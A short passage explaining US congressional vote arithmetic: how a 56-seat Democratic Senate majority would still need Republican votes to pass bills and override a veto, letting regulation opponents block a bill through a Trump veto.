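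Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even if all 56 Democrats voted together, they would need four Republicans to join them. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Opponents of regulation can therefore block a bill without winning over the new majority, as long as Trump, who agreed with them from the start, vetoes it and 34 senators vote to sustain the veto.
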